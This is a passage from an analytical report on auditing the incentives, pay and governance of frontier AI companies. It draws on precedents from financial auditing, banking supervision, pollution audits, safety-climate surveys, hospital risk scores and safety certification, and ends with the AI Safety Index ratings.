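They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, and the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

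An incentive auditor could do little at AAL-1, where the company's own statements are the main evidence about its organisation. At AAL-2 the auditor can see release checklists and records of how staff escalated concerns, enough to trace a release. No level specifically includes pay plans, but an AAL-3 auditor could demand them under the general power to examine any process.

However, examining pay plans does not require an AAL-3 audit. Audits at that level are expensive and difficult partly because they expose model weights and training data, which a thief could use to copy a dangerous system. A leaked bonus plan would embarrass the company but would not help anyone carry out an attack. A company could therefore add pay and budget records to an AAL-2 audit at little extra risk.

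Brundage and colleagues mention incentives in one place, where they argue that auditors need to know what incentives the writers of a company's documents faced to spot errors and deception. This helps auditors decide how far to trust the evidence. In an incentive audit, the auditor would also treat incentives as a possible cause of safety failures.

### An internal audit function

Many large companies also have internal auditors, who are usually employees but report directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible work of internal auditors at an AI company into three layers. Model-level audits check what a model can do, system-level audits check protections such as access controls and monitoring, and governance-level audits check who makes decisions and whether concerns reach those people.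 Incentives fit most naturally into the governance layer, which is also the cheapest to audit because auditors rely mainly on interviews and documents.

Governance audits can mislead if they are the only audits done. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and written incident policies, but attackers exploited known software weaknesses that it had not fixed. An auditor who examined only who was responsible for security could have approved the company's arrangements.

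For staffing, they favour an internal chief audit executive who can bring in outside specialists. Insiders know how the company works and can handle its most sensitive material without sending it elsewhere, but people outside the company may suspect them of "marking one's own homework". A fully external team looks more independent and is quicker to set up, but it knows less about the company and needs access to more of its secrets. A company can change its approach over time, as the British bank Monzo did when it moved from a fully external team in 2018 to a largely internal one by 2024.

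Gomez and colleagues think internal auditors should not receive rewards tied to developing or releasing models. That is difficult at a company that pays everyone partly in shares, because a critical report could lower the value of the auditor's own shares. Paying auditors only in cash would remove that conflict, but might make it hard to recruit people who would get shares on a product team.

Incentives also need reviewing more often than governance does. Gomez and colleagues consider annual reviews suitable for governance because decision rights and oversight structures change slowly. But they also report that major AI models appear about every 110 days, so a company on that schedule would release three models between annual audits. Financial pressure can change even faster, for example when a company falls just short of a revenue target. Their design allows unscheduled reviews that take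 six to eight weeks. The board could order one whenever the company changes its bonus plan or agrees to a new funding condition, without waiting for an incident.

### Precedents in accounting

Financial auditors already examine incentives when they look for fraud. *AS 2401*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US-listed companies, describes three conditions generally present when fraud occurs: someone has an incentive or is under pressure, circumstances provide an opportunity, and the person can rationalise the act. It warns that otherwise honest people may commit fraud under enough pressure.

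Its examples of pressure would be familiar to an incentive auditor:

- the company needs new loans or investment to stay competitive
- much of managers' pay depends on aggressive targets for the share price or results
- staff face excessive pressure to meet sales or profit goals
- the company is growing unusually fast compared with others in its industry

A related standard, PCAOB's *AS 2110*, requires auditors to read executive officers' employment and pay contracts. Now that Anthropic is listed, its financial auditor has to read its chief executive's contract, so it would not be unusual for an incentive auditor to ask for the same document. But the rule covers only executive officers, not the managers who decide how long a test should run.

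Rules outside the United States are also becoming stricter. The revised fraud standard from IAASB (2025), the board that sets international auditing standards, applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. It will require auditors to apply a "fraud lens" when they assess risks. The board also links the revision to its standard on whether a company can stay in business, because fraud and financial distress often occur together.

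Under these standards, auditors use incentives mainly to decide where to look. An auditor who learns that a sales director's bonus depends on December revenue can check December's sales more carefully, perhaps by visiting the warehouse unannounced. An incentive auditor could use a large launch bonus to decide which releases to trace. The financial auditor can then compare the accounts with invoices and bank statements, but the incentive auditor has no comparable record of how much testing a new AI model should have had.

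Two other differences limit the precedent. Fraud is deliberate by definition, so the three conditions may not reveal a company whose standards have slipped without anyone intending it. And almost every frontier AI company is growing fast, needs outside money and pays its managers in shares, so the checklist would flag them all.

### Precedents in banking

After the 2008 crisis, US regulators began to review bankers' pay as a source of risk. Under their 2010 guidance, they assessed whether pay balanced risk against reward, whether the bank's controls supported that balance, and whether the board supervised it. The guidance covered executives and groups of ordinary staff, such as loan officers, who could together expose a bank to serious losses. At an AI company, the equivalent groups might be testers and product managers.

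Bank supervisors can compare pay plans across many banks, which an auditor hired by one company cannot do. A plan that pays 40% of a bonus for launches stands out if every competitor pays 10%. The Dutch central bank also studies behaviour directly, and has employed psychologists to interview directors, survey staff and observe board meetings to see whether anyone challenges a dominant chief executive. Directors may behave better when a supervisor is in the room, so the observers also need minutes of meetings they did not attend.

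Supervisors with the power to review pay may still miss problems with it. The US guidance was already in force when Wells Fargo employees were trying to meet their sales targets by opening accounts without customers' permission.

### What the law requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to a legal requirement to examine incentives. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and many frontier developers have signed it. As Gomez and colleagues explain, signatories must decide who is responsible for assessing whether they manage the gravest risks adequately, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. They can choose insiders or outsiders to do the work.

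The same part of the code gives examples of a healthy risk culture, including incentives that discourage staff from taking excessive risks, enough independence for the people who assess those risks, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. An incentive audit could provide evidence on all of these. But the code does not require one, so a company could describe its own incentives and report that they are healthy.

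California's SB 53, which protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, also requires the larger developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that put it into effect. The law does not require an outside audit or any information about staff pay. New York's RAISE Act similarly relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports.

These state laws also leave out some harms that could earn a company revenue. According to Brundage and colleagues, neither law covers what they call emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, and the EU code covers them only partly. A company could comply with both state laws while paying its product managers to increase the hours that lonely people spend talking to its chatbot.

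### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The six companies that promised independent audits in September will hire their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions.

Under this system, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Comparing the price of an audit with the cost of doing it properly could also work for AI companies. If a proper AAL-2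 audit costs at least $1 million, an auditor who offers one for $100,000 is unlikely to do the work.

The two-year experiment covered 473 plants and assigned about half of them at random to a new system with four changes:

- Researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning.
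- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to do this. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from choosing more honest firms.

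Pollution from the plants also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so these plants faced the greatest risk from accurate reports. An AI company may have less reason to improve after a critical audit if no regulator, insurer or customer will act on it.

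Because the changes were made together, the experiment cannot show how much difference the source of payment made on its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, repeat measurements would do little, because auditors known for leniency would still win business. Without repeat measurements, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor.

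The whole Gujarat package would be hard to copy for incentive audits. Engineers there could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney again, but there is no way to measure the true influence of a bonus on a decision. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a second auditor with the same access could repeat an audit to check its quality, but the two auditors could agree and both be wrong. If their pay depended on agreeing, each would have a reason to write what they expected the other to write.

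Auditors also need enough clients to be independent. Under rules in other industries, an auditor counts as dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An audit firm whose only clients were the six companies in the September accord would get about 17% of its fees from each if it worked equally for all of them. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher threshold. They also list other sources of payment, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator and an industry-wide levy. Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to want accurate audits, but they might care little about harms they do not cover.

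Many of the experts best qualified to audit AI companies own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let other team members take part if they disclosed their shares. That exception is harder to defend in an incentive audit, because the auditors are examining how owning shares affects people's judgement.

### When companies learn the test

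A company that knows what an auditor measures can change what is measured without changing the incentive. For example, it could abolish its launch bonus and pay the same people a "discretionary award" a month after every launch. The auditor would catch this by comparing the pay plan with the payroll. A manager who promotes people for finishing on time is harder to detect, because no payment is linked to the launch.

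Companies can also prepare for a visit. In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day. An auditor of AI companies can reduce this problem by examining releases that the company finished before it knew about the audit.

An indicator can become less informative even if nobody cheats. In October 2011 the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, issued guidance on disclosing cybersecurity risks. *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors* (Li, No and Wang, 2018) compared companies' disclosures with the security incidents they later reported. Before the guidance, companies that mentioned cybersecurity as a risk were more likely to report an incident later. Afterwards, the link was no longer statistically significant. Li and colleagues suggest that the guidance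 may have encouraged companies to disclose the risk whether or not they faced much of it.

In a hypothetical group of 200 companies, 40 have weak security and a 20% chance of a breach, while the other 160 have a 5% chance.

| | Before guidance | After guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Weak companies that mention the risk | 30 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Strong companies that mention the risk | 16 of 160 | 144 of 160 |
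| Breach rate among companies that mention it | 14.8% | 8.1% |
| Breach rate among companies that do not | 6.0% | 6.7% |

The gap between the two breach rates has fallen from almost nine percentage points to less than two, even though no company's security has changed and every disclosure is true. The second comparison is also less reliable, because only 18 companies still disclose nothing. A loss of statistical significance in the real study could likewise mean that the link had weakened, that too few non-disclosing companies remained to detect it, or both.

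The length of a company's cybersecurity disclosure was still related to later incidents. Length varies even when every company discloses something, so it can help distinguish between them. An incentive auditor should therefore prefer measures of degree, such as the share of a bonus that depends on safety, to questions that every company will soon answer with "yes".

AI risk disclosures are now spreading in a similar way. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk in 2023 and 72% did in 2025. The mere presence of such a warning now reveals little about a company. Incentive audits could become just as uninformative if regulators required every AI company to state that its pay plans support safety.

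Compulsory disclosure can work better when it consists of records that are hard to rephrase. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after their owners had to include safety records in financial reports. An owner can still hide an injury, but cannot meet the requirement with a general statement of commitment to safety. An AI company's nearest equivalents are dated test logs and payroll records. Auditors could also keep part of each year's sample secret until they arrive, as Gujarat's engineers did, so that a company would have to prepare every release as if auditors would check it.

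## Whether organisational audits predicted failures in other industries

Even if an auditor obtains every record and catches every attempt at gaming, the score may not help predict which company will have the next accident. Incentive audits of AI companies are too new for anyone to have tested whether their scores predict accidents. Other industries have scored whole organisations for decades, and researchers have compared some of those scores with what happened afterwards.

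Single features of a company, such as a chief executive's option pay or the standing of a bank's risk managers, have sometimes preceded trouble. Audits and ratings combine many features, so useless ones may obscure a useful one. A score has to come before the outcome to count as a forecast. It should also work on companies and years that its designers did not use to build it, but few studies have tested this.

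### Commercial governance ratings

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, several firms sold investors ratings of how well companies were governed. One of them, The Corporate Library, advertised that before Enron, WorldCom and five other companies collapsed, it had identified their boards as likely to have problems. This list is weak evidence without the number of companies that received the same warning and had no trouble.

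In *Rating the ratings*, Daines, Gow and Larcker (2010) tested four commercial governance ratings and concluded that the ratings did not predict well enough to support most of the raters' claims. In a 2008 working paper version, they compared the ratings available on 31 December 2005 with later accounting restatements (a company's corrections to accounts it has already published), shareholder lawsuits and company performance.

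If the four ratings measured the same thing, they should have roughly agreed. Researchers measure agreement with a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. The ratings from Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and GovernanceMetrics International (GMI) had a correlation of 0.48. The other five pairs ranged from −0.01 to 0.08, so a company's grade depended heavily on which firm graded it.

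GMI's rating was the best predictor of restatements. Daines and colleagues built a model from ordinary financial facts, such as a company's size, debt and cash flow, and flagged every company with at least a 10% predicted chance of a restatement. They then added GMI's rating to the model. Of the 1,489 companies in this test, 108 restated their accounts.

| | Financial facts only | With GMI's rating |
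|---|---|---|
| Companies flagged | 98 | 240 |
| Flagged companies that restated | 11 | 28 |
| Flagged companies that did not | 87 | 212 |
| Share of flagged companies that restated | 11% | 12% |

With the rating, the model caught 17 more restatements, mainly because it flagged more than twice as many companies. Its warnings were hardly more reliable than without the rating. An investor who strongly wants to avoid owning a company that restates might still accept the extra false alarms.

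Even this result may be too favourable. The restatements covered accounts for 2004 to 2007, so some of the faulty accounts were older than the rating. Daines and colleagues also tested the model on the same companies they had used to build it, and a model usually performs better on those than on new ones.

The order of events was clearer in the lawsuit test, because it counted only lawsuits from the two years after the rating date. The best predictor of lawsuits was a rating by a firm called Audit Integrity. It was based mainly on companies' accounts and depended less than the other ratings on boards and takeover rules. With this rating added, the model flagged 37 more companies and gave nine more correct warnings. That is about one correct warning for every four extra flags, while fewer than 4% of all the companies faced a lawsuit. Kellogg Insight's *Rating the Raters of Corporate Governance*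 (2010) reports that this rating was also the best at predicting company performance.

The ISS rating had almost no predictive value in the main tests, although it did predict restatements among the companies that all four firms had rated. ISS said it had run more than 4,000 statistical tests to link governance to risk and performance. Even if governance had no effect, about 200 of 4,000 tests would appear significant at the usual 5% level. ISS may have built some of these chance results into its formula, though Daines and colleagues did not establish this.

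Companies took the ratings seriously anyway. In one survey, directors said a low governance rating was a red flag that made them monitor management more closely. RiskMetrics, which had bought ISS, dropped its single governance score in February 2010. According to Kellogg Insight, the replacement no longer gave companies extra credit for sending their directors on courses run by ISS itself.

### Safety climate and injuries

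Governance raters mostly worked from public documents, whereas safety climate researchers survey employees. Safety climate is employees' shared view of how much their organisation values safety over output. In a typical survey, staff rate how strongly they agree that managers put safety before deadlines, or that they can report a mistake without fear. Researchers use the broader term "safety culture" for the beliefs behind these views, but surveys of climate and culture often include similar questions.

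Many of the early studies compared survey scores with injuries from the months or years before the survey. Those injuries could have caused the poor scores, because people who have seen a colleague hurt may lose confidence in their managers. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010), a meta-analysis combining the results of earlier studies, examined separately whether injuries predicted scores and whether scores predicted injuries. It looked at whole groups, such as teams or worksites.

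Across ten sets of data, injuries had a correlation of −0.29 with safety climate measured afterwards. Across 11 sets, climate had a correlation of −0.24 with later injuries. In both cases, a better climate went with fewer injuries. Injuries therefore predicted climate slightly better than climate predicted injuries, but Beus and colleagues called the difference very small. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke had found a stronger link in studies that measured climate first, but it mixed individuals' opinions with the shared views of groups.

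One of the larger figures in this field is an average correlation of −0.39 between group safety climate and injuries, which *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) found across six studies, as reported in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014). The analysis did not separate injuries that came before the climate survey from those that came after, so part of the correlation may reflect employees reacting to past accidents rather than climate predicting later ones.

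A correlation of −0.24 is too weak to identify dangerous workplaces reliably. If an auditor ranked 200 sites by safety climate, about 58 of the 100 lowest-ranked sites would have an above-average injury rate in the following period, compared with about 50 of 100 sites chosen at random. This estimate assumes that both climate and injury rates follow a bell curve.

Beus and colleagues also estimated that the true correlation between climate and later injuries could differ widely from the average, lying anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18 depending on the workplace. A survey might therefore be an excellent warning in some workplaces and useless in others. The correlation was also weaker in studies that counted injuries over a longer period, perhaps because new managers, equipment or procedures had changed the workplace since the survey.

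Employees' view of how committed managers were to safety was the surveys' most dependable predictor of later injuries, with a correlation of −0.30 (estimated range −0.41 to −0.18). Groups that gave their safety procedures better scores had slightly more injuries later, with a correlation of 0.19. That figure comes from only four small data sets and may be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that good procedures alone mean a safe workplace.

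Some surveys also asked how dangerous the job was. Beus and colleagues excluded this from their definition of safety climate, because firefighting is dangerous however well a fire service is run. Including such questions made the link with past injuries look stronger. An AI company's staff survey could have the same flaw if it asked whether the company's models were dangerous. A high danger rating might reflect the models' abilities rather than how managers treat safety work.

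The evidence is thinnest for serious harm. Only two datasets measured climate and then tracked injuries serious enough that US employers must record them, and the correlation was −0.08. The datasets covered only 50 groups in total, too few to distinguish a moderate link from no link. Injury records are also incomplete. A US government audit suggested that employees leave up to two-thirds of workplace injuries unreported, partly because they fear punishment or losing a bonus. If staff at badly run sites report least, those sites will look safer than they are, and the survey will seem to predict injuries less well than it does.

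### Surveys at US nuclear plants

Nuclear power plants offer a better test for an auditor worried about rare disasters, because regulators record many small signs of trouble at each plant. Morrow and colleagues worked for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. They used a survey from summer 2010 that covered 63 sites, 97% of those operating in the United States, and had usable answers from 2,876 people. This let them compare each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and in 2011.

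The overall score had statistically significant links, all in the expected direction, with seven of the 11 measures a year later.

| Measure in 2011 | Correlation with the 2010 survey |
|---|---|
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.45 |
| Safety complaints made to the regulator | −0.36 |
| Power production lost to unplanned events | −0.31 |
| Level of extra oversight by the regulator | −0.30 |
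| Emergency or other unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.27 |
| Inspection findings about fixing known problems | −0.27 |
| Unresolved patterns in inspection findings | −0.26 |
| Injuries that caused lost or restricted work | −0.25 (not significant) |

The other three measures, which included human errors, also had no significant link. If the survey had been useless and the measures unrelated to each other, chance would have produced a significant result for about one measure in 20. Seven out of 11 is far more than that, although some of the measures overlap.

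Morrow and colleagues found it particularly interesting that injuries were the exception, since injury rates are among the most common measures of safety. In 2011 injuries narrowly missed significance, with a correlation of −0.25 when one of −0.26 was significant. But in 2010 the correlation with injuries was almost exactly zero, while six other measures had significant correlations. An auditor who judged the survey by injuries alone could easily have dismissed it.

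Staff answers about the organisation were more informative than answers about themselves. Nearly everyone agreed with statements about themselves, such as that they were responsible for raising safety concerns, and the average score was 6.54 out of 7. The answers were therefore no help in telling good sites from bad ones, and they had few links with performance. Questions about whether colleagues promptly reported problems were much more informative. Sites that scored badly on these had more complaints to the regulator in the same year and the next.

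Morrow and colleagues did not test whether the survey improved on a forecast based on the previous year's record, which is a large gap for anyone who wants to use such surveys for prediction. A site with many shutdowns in 2010 may simply have had many in 2011 too, and its staff would have known about the first year's problems when they answered. The researchers also had only one survey, and described their findings as exploratory.

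The 63 nuclear sites were too few to show reliably which questions mattered most. When nine groups of questions were put into one model, they seemed to explain 20% of the differences between sites in unplanned shutdowns in 2011. After a standard correction for the number of groups, the figure fell to 6%, and the model was not statistically significant. There are far fewer frontier AI companies than nuclear sites, so an auditor who tried nine indicators on them could fit their past records perfectly without learning anything about which indicators predict failures.

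The study links staff opinion to events such as unplanned shutdowns, which are closer to a reactor accident than minor injuries are. It cannot establish that a survey predicts a meltdown, because no US plant had one in these two years. One site asked to be left out because it was preparing for another review of its organisation. This hardly matters here, since only two sites were missing, but if AI companies could decline a survey, those that did might be the ones whose answers outsiders most needed.

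### Risk scores for English hospitals

The Care Quality Commission, which regulates healthcare in England, tried to forecast bad care without a special staff survey. Its Intelligent Monitoring tool combined about 150 existing indicators for each hospital trust, an organisation that runs one or more public hospitals. The indicators included death rates, waiting times, whistleblower reports, staff and patient surveys, and how many health workers had a flu vaccination. The regulator hoped to send inspectors first to the trusts with the worst scores.

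For each indicator a trust received 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk. The overall score was

R = sum of the scores/(2 × number of indicators)

A trust with 150 indicators, of which eight scored 1 and two scored 2, would score 12 out of a possible 300, or 4%. The regulator sorted the results into six bands, and 4% fell in the fourth, towards the safer end. Every indicator had the same weight, so a high death rate counted no more than a low rate of flu vaccination.

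*Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared these scores with 103 later inspections of 90 trusts. The inspections took place an average of 77 days after the scores. Large teams of specialists visited each trust and rated it outstanding, good, requiring improvement or inadequate. In the table, the two lower ratings count as poor.

| Risk band before the inspection | Later rated poor | Later rated good or outstanding | Share rated poor |
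|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (bands 1–3) | 39 | 11 | 78% |
| Low risk (bands 4–6) | 43 | 10 | 81% |

The supposedly safer trusts did slightly worse. The tool classified 49 of the 103 trusts correctly (47.6%). Calling every trust poor without looking at any data would have been right 80% of the time.

The tool did somewhat better at finding the worst trusts. Inspectors rated six of the 27 trusts in the highest risk band (22%) as inadequate, compared with seven of the other 76 (9%). That difference could be due to chance, and the regulator would have missed more than half of the inadequate trusts if it had inspected only the highest band.

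Griffiths and colleagues could not tell why the tool failed. Giving every indicator equal weight may have obscured the useful ones. Most of the data covered whole trusts, so a dangerous ward in an otherwise good hospital might not have changed the score. Inspectors and indicators may also have measured different things, or the inspectors' ratings may have been unreliable, which is still an open possibility. *Analysis of Care Quality Commission data on inspections, assessments and ratings* (2024) was part of an official review that examined whether the regulator's methods for inspections and ratings were suitable.

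The inspectors' rating is an opinion about the quality of care, not a count of patients harmed, so a tool that failed to predict the rating might still have predicted deaths, although there is no guarantee that it did. The order of inspections could also be biased, because the regulator may have used private information to visit certain low-scoring trusts early.

An earlier tool for targeting English hospital inspections had shown signs of success, but the standards, the inspections and the available data all later changed. An older scoring system's success is therefore weak evidence that its replacement works, even when the same kind of regulator uses both on the same hospitals.

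After the study, the regulator replaced Intelligent Monitoring. UKRI's *Using big data to detect failing hospitals* quotes the regulator as saying it had looked for the indicators most strongly related to its quality ratings. That is a sensible way to build a tool, but ISS had also chosen its governance variables by looking for relationships in past data. The new tool needs to be tested on inspections that were not used to choose its indicators.

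Patients may have been a better source of information. LSE's *Predicting inspection outcomes* reports that people who use hospitals can collectively identify poor care. The old tool already included patient surveys, but they made up only a few of its roughly 150 indicators.

### Safety certificates

A company can also pay an outside body to certify its safety management. For about two decades the main international standard was OHSAS 18001, which ISO 45001 has since replaced. OHSAS 18001 required companies to have certain processes for managing safety, but did not set a maximum number of injuries. Certification therefore resembles an audit of whether an AI company has a safety policy and follows it.

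Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, linked certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries at individual sites. They found that sites that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than similar sites that did not. They estimate that the number of cases fell by a further 20% after certification.

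To separate the two effects, they matched certified sites with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed. Suppose both groups start with 50 injuries a year. If the uncertified group falls to 45 and the certified group to 36, the certified group has 20% fewer injuries than expected. Other changes could still explain some of the difference. For example, a new plant manager might have both applied for the certificate and repaired old machines.

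A buyer choosing a supplier gains from both effects, because it only wants to know which site is safer. A government that made certification compulsory would lose the first effect, because careless companies would have to get certificates too. That might leave only the 20% improvement, which could be smaller at companies that had not wanted the certificate.

Spanish data are less encouraging. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) compared 1,898 certified companies with 3,249 others. Certified companies had 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and the others had 62, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fatal accidents were more frequent at certified companies, at 0.59 per 1,000 employees compared with 0.05.

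This does not show that certification causes deaths, because the figures do not adjust for industry and the researchers found that certification was more common in dangerous industries. The survey also asked about accidents in the previous two years, so it cannot show whether certificates predict later accidents, and some companies may have sought one because of an accident. The US study followed sites over time and deserves much more weight as evidence on whether certificates can serve as a warning sign.

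Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, also found better safety after certification in a sample of 211 US manufacturers. The gains were larger at companies with more complex and more tightly coupled operations, the two features that Perrow regarded as the source of accidents no management could fully prevent. The study measured overall safety performance, not rare disasters, so it doesn't refute Perrow, but it suggests that formal safety management can improve safety even in complex operations.

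### Warnings at Texas City

An audit can correctly identify a danger and still not prevent an accident. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 workers and injured about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found that surveys, studies and audits had already revealed deep-seated safety problems at the refinery, but that managers had done too little about them, too late.

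One of the warnings came close to an incentive audit. Consultants surveyed and interviewed the refinery's staff and delivered their findings about two months before the explosion. Many workers thought they could be killed at work on any given day. They also believed the site rewarded production and keeping to budget above everything else.

BP then appointed an independent panel, led by former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine safety at its five US refineries. The Baker Panel's January 2007 report concluded that BP had mistaken a drop in injuries such as falls and cuts for evidence that it was also controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Transocean made a similar mistake in its bonus formula a few years later.

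The panel also criticised BP's own safety audits. Auditors had focused more on whether the refineries had the legally required management systems than on whether those systems worked. The same problems recurred in successive audits, which the panel took as a sign that BP was not finding and correcting the underlying causes.

This weakness may be common. *Audit masquerade* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) found that corrective actions following safety audits mostly dealt with documents and management systems, and seldom with the hazards themselves. An auditor who finds an out-of-date form can ask for a new one and confirm within a week that it exists. It is harder to write a corrective action for a plant that rewards production over safety, and harder still to prove that the plant has completed it.

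Government inspections do not always have much effect either. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* summarises studies of the US workplace safety regulator, some of which found that inspections had little or no effect on injuries, while others found a decline.

Morrow and colleagues list five accidents in which investigators blamed safety culture, including Texas City, Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima. Because the list includes only disasters, it cannot show how often warnings about safety culture are correct.

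Audits are hard to judge from accident statistics because companies may fix the problems an audit finds. Suppose an audit gives bad scores to 20 of 100 companies. Each of the 20 has a 30% chance of an accident if it changes nothing, and each of the other 80 has a 5% chance. If the 20 ignore their scores, about six of them will have an accident, and the audit will look like an excellent forecast. If they all repair the problems and reduce their risk to 5%, about one will have an accident, and researchers will find no link between scores and accidents even though the audit prevented about five.

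Judging how well an audit predicted failures therefore also requires knowing what companies did about their scores. Such changes probably don't explain the English hospital tool's poor predictions, because a large trust has little time to change much in 77 days. They could matter more for governance ratings, since companies changed their practices to improve their ratings, although changing a board's formal rules may not have made the accounts any more honest. Auditors of AI companies should record which recommendations each company carried out and when, so that later researchers can tell whether a predicted failure didn't happen because the forecast was wrong or because the company fixed the problem.

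### What separated the better predictors

The table compares the main studies. "New data" means data that nobody had used to design or fit the score.

| Study | Score | Outcome | Effect | Time order | Held in new data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daines and colleagues | four governance ratings | restatements, lawsuits, performance | weak; GMI's rating caught 17 more restatements and added 125 false alarms | score first for lawsuits, partly unclear for restatements | no separate test of the models |
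| Beus and colleagues | safety climate surveys | injuries | correlation of −0.24 | score first | average of 11 sets of data, with wide variation |
| Morrow and colleagues | staff survey at nuclear sites | 11 measures of plant performance | seven significant links, from −0.26 to −0.45 | score first | one survey, not repeated |
| Griffiths and colleagues | hospital risk score | inspectors' ratings | 47.6% accuracy | score first | no, it failed on new inspections |
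| Viswanathan and colleagues | safety certificate | injuries and illnesses | 20% fewer cases | compared before and after | not tested as a forecast |
| Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues | safety certificate | accidents | loose relationship | accidents from the previous two years | not a forecast |

The staff surveys did better than the hospital score and most of the governance ratings, perhaps because employees see things that public records leave out, such as whether a supervisor gets angry about a delay. But this cannot be the whole explanation, since the hospital score included surveys and whistleblowers' reports, and the index of banks' risk managers predicted losses from public filings alone.

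Audits seem to have predicted failures better when they had a narrower focus. The bank index covered only risk managers, and it predicted the kind of losses they are supposed to prevent. Audit Integrity looked mainly at accounts and did best at predicting lawsuits, many of which presumably concerned what companies had told investors. In the climate surveys, the best predictor was whether managers were committed to safety. The broad governance and hospital scores added up many features that were only loosely related to any particular failure, so a change in the total was hard to interpret.

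This pattern comes from a few studies with different outcomes, and it has exceptions. For example, a safety certificate covering a company's whole management system was associated with fewer injuries in the United States. Certifiers were not trying to predict a specific kind of accident, but they did visit sites, and companies had to volunteer and pay. Successful predictions may also be overrepresented in the published studies, because a finding that a survey predicts nothing may be harder to publish.

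The pattern is still a reason for an incentive auditor not to give the whole company a single grade. An auditor who scored deadline pressure on safety tests separately could compare that score with failures that better testing would have caught. Combining it with scores for the board's independence, the source of revenue and the founders' shares would make it harder to interpret a bad result or explain a wrong forecast.

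Even the better instruments were too weak to rank a few companies with confidence. Suppose an incentive audit predicted safety failures as well as managers' commitment predicted later injuries, a correlation of −0.30. Of two AI companies, the one with the worse score would have the worse record about 60% of the time. An insurer covering hundreds of factories could profit from those odds, but a regulator deciding which of two companies to restrict would be wrong about 40% of the time.

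## Whether ratings of AI companies track incidents

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether ratings of AI companies predict their later incidents. Several groups now rate these companies and others keep databases of AI incidents, which could supply data for such a test. But the raters work mostly from public documents, which leave out much of what an incentive auditor would ask for, and the databases depend heavily on what journalists cover.

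### The AI Safety Index

One of the broadest ratings is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the summer edition in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, France's Mistral, and the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

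Only four of the 37 indicators concern governance. Three are about whistleblowing, and the fourth is about whether a company's legal structure lets it put safety before profit. For six of the nine companies, the experts received little more on this question than the words "For-profit company".

No indicator covers pay, revenue or release deadlines. A company could double its launch bonuses without changing anything the experts graded. The institute accepts that, by focusing on practices outsiders can observe, it may undervalue things that are hard to measure, such as safety culture.

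The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five of the nine returned. Each expert graded the subjects closest to their own field and decided how to weight each indicator, and the institute averaged the results. One expert might mark a company down for its legal structure and another for its whistleblowing policy, so if the governance grade predicted incidents, nobody could tell which feature mattered.

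The experts also had to decide how to treat missing information. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three companies failed on governance. Those grades may reflect poor governance, or only a lack of published information about it.

### Scores for written commitments

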